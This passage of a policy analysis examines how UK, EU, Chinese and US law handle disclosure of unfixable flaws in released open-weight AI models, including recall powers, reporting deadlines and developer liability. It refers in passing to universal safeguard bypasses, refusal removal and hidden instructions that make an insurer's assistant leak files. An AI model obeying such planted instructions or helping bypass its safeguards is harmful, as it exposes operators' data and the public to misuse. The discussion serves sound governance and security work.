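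The UK government says the code is unlikely to apply to organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them, a description that probably fits much of what Hugging Face does. This is a significant gap because a notice on the download page is one of the few ways to reach new users of an old model.

The code has since become a European standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the requirements on unfixable flaws and the caveat about open-source models almost word for word. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it. A large buyer could require a supplier to follow it when contracting for the installation and maintenance of an open-weight model,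 but most people who publish altered copies have no such contract with anyone.

### The European Union's power to order a recall

The EU's binding AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so the exemption is least likely to cover the largest open-weight models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the same exception in the voluntary code that helps providers comply with the Act.

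The EU AI Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If a provider learns of a dangerous bypass before it has caused such harm, the provider has no incident to report, although it may have to revise its assessment of the model's risks.

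The European Commission's strongest power comes from Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an official evaluation has found seriously concerning, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission can enforce these rules from August 2026.

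For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what people already have. A developer can withdraw an open-weight model from its own pages, as Microsoft and Runway did, but it cannot recall the model, and a fine for failing to do so would be hard to justify. The Commission could still ask for measures the developer can take, such as releasing a corrected version, posting a prominent warning, or helping platforms that want to recognise copies. An order to stop distribution would do the most good in the first hours after release, but an official evaluation is unlikely to finish that soon.

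According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. This is close to the view that effort should shift to before release.

According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so it does not get this extra time.

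### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers published weights

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not legally binding. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Act covers software that people download or install and run on their own systems, but usually not software that they use remotely. The Act may therefore cover a downloaded model that nobody can repair, but not a website chatbot that its developer can repair in a day.

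Weights may not count as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code, because a weights file contains numbers that other code reads. A product that includes both the weights and the code to run them fits the definition better.

The developer must also have placed the product on the EU market. Free and open-source software supplied without charge normally does not count as placed on the market, but Orrick reports an exception for developers that use it to make money from other products or services. Moonshot might fall under that exception because it gives away weights and sells access to the same models through its API. A developer that only offers optional paid support would not. Some open-weight models may not qualify as open source, because the Act requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

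If the Act does apply, the manufacturer must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. Both go to the national computer emergency team where the manufacturer has its main base, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them about any steps they can take.

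The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the trigger as a "corrective or mitigating measure", so releasing a filter might start the 14-day period even if nobody can correct the weights. If no such measure exists, the manufacturer must still send the first two reports, but the final one may never become due.

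The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This excludes most misuse flaws, because someone who uses a bypass on their own copy is the owner. The two EU laws would probably apply as follows:

| Event | Report under the Cyber Resilience Act | Incident report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher privately reports a flaw that nobody has exploited | No | No |
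| Thieves use hidden instructions to make the insurer's assistant leak files | Yes, if the model is a product on the EU market | Possibly, if the model has systemic risk and the harm is serious enough |
| Someone uses a bypass on a private copy and harms nobody | No | No |
| Someone uses a bypass on a private copy to prepare an attack that kills people | Probably not, because the owner of the copy consented | Probably, if the model has systemic risk |

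In the last case, the report comes after the deaths, and only if somebody works out which model the attacker used.

The duties that start in 2027 may matter more to operators. Orrick says manufacturers may sell a product only after sufficiently addressing its remaining risks, and that they may have to change its design or intended purpose if no other measure is adequate. They must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after about three months, but continued downloads of WizardLM-2 suggest people keep using old models long after their developers have moved on.

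The Act also places responsibility on companies closer to the user. A company that builds an open-source model into a product and sells it must make sure the whole product complies, although it is not responsible for the model's own compliance. A company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer under the Act, and retraining a model and selling the result could count as a substantial modification. Making sellers responsible makes sense for operator-facing flaws, because the seller knows its customers and can add a filter or restrict the model's access to files, which the original developer cannot do for them.

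### China's limits on publication

China's main rules on disclosure are the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which three government bodies issued in 2021. These binding rules cover hardware and software. A company must report a vulnerability in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, arrange a fix promptly and tell affected users how to get the fix. The reporting duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the vulnerability, so it begins earlier than under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

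The provisions encourage finders to tell the company but do not require it. They are much stricter about publication:

- A finder may not publish a vulnerability before the company has provided a remedy. If the finder thinks earlier publication is necessary, the finder and the company must assess this together and report to the industry and public security ministries, which decide what happens next.
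- A finder may not publish tools designed to exploit the vulnerability.
- A finder who publishes a vulnerability must publish a remedy or preventive measures at the same time.
- Nobody may give unpublished details to a foreign organisation or individual, except the company that makes the product.

The provisions predate today's open-weight models and do not mention weights, so it is unclear how far they apply to these models. On a strict reading, the first rule could keep an unfixable flaw secret permanently unless the ministries agree to publish it. On a looser reading, a corrected version of the model counts as a remedy, so the finder could publish as soon as that version came out, while all the old copies were still vulnerable.

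The restriction on foreign recipients could cause more trouble. Suppose a researcher in China finds a universal bypass that works on both Kimi and Claude. The researcher could tell Moonshot and Anthropic, because each makes one of the affected products. But the rule seems to prohibit sending the details to CERT/CC, to a foreign clearinghouse, or to an American company that runs Kimi for its customers, even though that company might be best able to block the bypass. Researchers outside China are beyond the rule's practical reach and can tell anyone, as FAR.AI did when it published its findings on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

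Under the two-day rule, the Chinese government also learns of a flaw before most users do. Any advantage this gives its hackers shrinks as people install the patch for ordinary software, but with an operator-facing flaw in released weights, it could last as long as companies in other countries keep running the old version. Those companies have good reason to want a warning at about the same time as the ministry gets one.

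China also regulates generative AI services under interim measures from 2023. Özcan and colleagues say that these cover open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with issues raised by advanced models, such as testing for unexpected behaviour.

### Early access and legal protection in the United States

No US federal law specifically requires developers to tell people who have copies of an open-weight model about a flaw they cannot fix. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did over Nomad's handling of vulnerability reports, but it usually does so only after consumers have suffered a loss.

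An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. A month of testing would be longer than either of Moonshot's recent hosted periods. But a voluntary framework does not guarantee that testers will receive the weights or that developers will delay a release, and Chinese developers have little reason to join an American one. The government can be much more forceful with a hosted model, as its export controls on Fable 5 showed that month.

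Finders also need to know whether testing could get them sued or prosecuted. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy was written for security flaws, and it does not stop a company from suing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful output from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that existing promises not to sue may not cover safeguard bypasses because many developers exclude them from their security programmes.

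People who test open-weight models face less risk under anti-hacking law, because they can run the model on their own computers without entering anyone else's system. They may still be breaking the model's licence, and some tests carry other legal risks. For example, someone who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime if it does. A developer's promise not to take legal action would not protect them, because a company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law.

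A useful promise for open-weight models would therefore be fairly narrow. The developer would agree not to enforce its licence against good-faith testers, including those who remove a model's refusals to see what it can do, as long as they report serious findings and do not share the altered weights. Developers could easily add this to their licences.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Even a developer that welcomes research may hesitate to put a report on file because it fears negligence claims, a concern Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. To win such a claim, an injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the developer's records show that it knew about the danger.

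Developers take liability seriously. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traced to a frontier model. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI withdrew some of its support after a public backlash, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. This does not prove that any company has ignored a report for legal reasons.

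The problem is worse for open weights. When a developer fixes a flaw reported in a hosted model, its records show that it acted responsibly. It can't fix copies of weights it has already released, so its records may show that it knew of the danger for years while people kept using them. Fear of such evidence could also discourage testing before release, because a record of dangerous results would be damaging if the developer published the weights anyway.

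Ignoring the report is a poor defence, however, because the finder still has the email and can testify about when it was sent. A court may also ask what the developer could reasonably have done, and American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. A developer that could warn operators for $20,000, and expected the warning to prevent $500,000 of losses, would struggle to justify saying nothing. Nobody could reasonably blame it for failing to recall the weights, since that was impossible at any cost. For an operator-facing flaw, a developer that gives a prompt warning and keeps a record of it is probably in a better position than one that never opened the message.

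A warning protects a developer less well against claims over a misuse flaw, because it does not stop someone who wants the harmful help. The injured person may instead argue that the developer should never have released the weights. That claim would depend mainly on what the developer knew before release and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A bypass reported after release provides little evidence about either.

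Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by making liability depend less on what a developer knew. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. A developer that is liable whether or not it knew of a defect gains much less by refusing to hear about it. The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is also unsettled whether a court would call a model defective because someone bypassed its refusals.

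Another way would be to bar claimants from using a developer's acceptance of a report as evidence against it, provided the developer warned operators within a set time. US federal courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. They refuse to accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The new rule should not exclude evidence of what the developer knew before it released the weights, because it could still have prevented the harm then.

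An independent clearinghouse would help without any change in the law. It would keep its own dated copy of each report, so a developer could no longer avoid a record by not reading its inbox.
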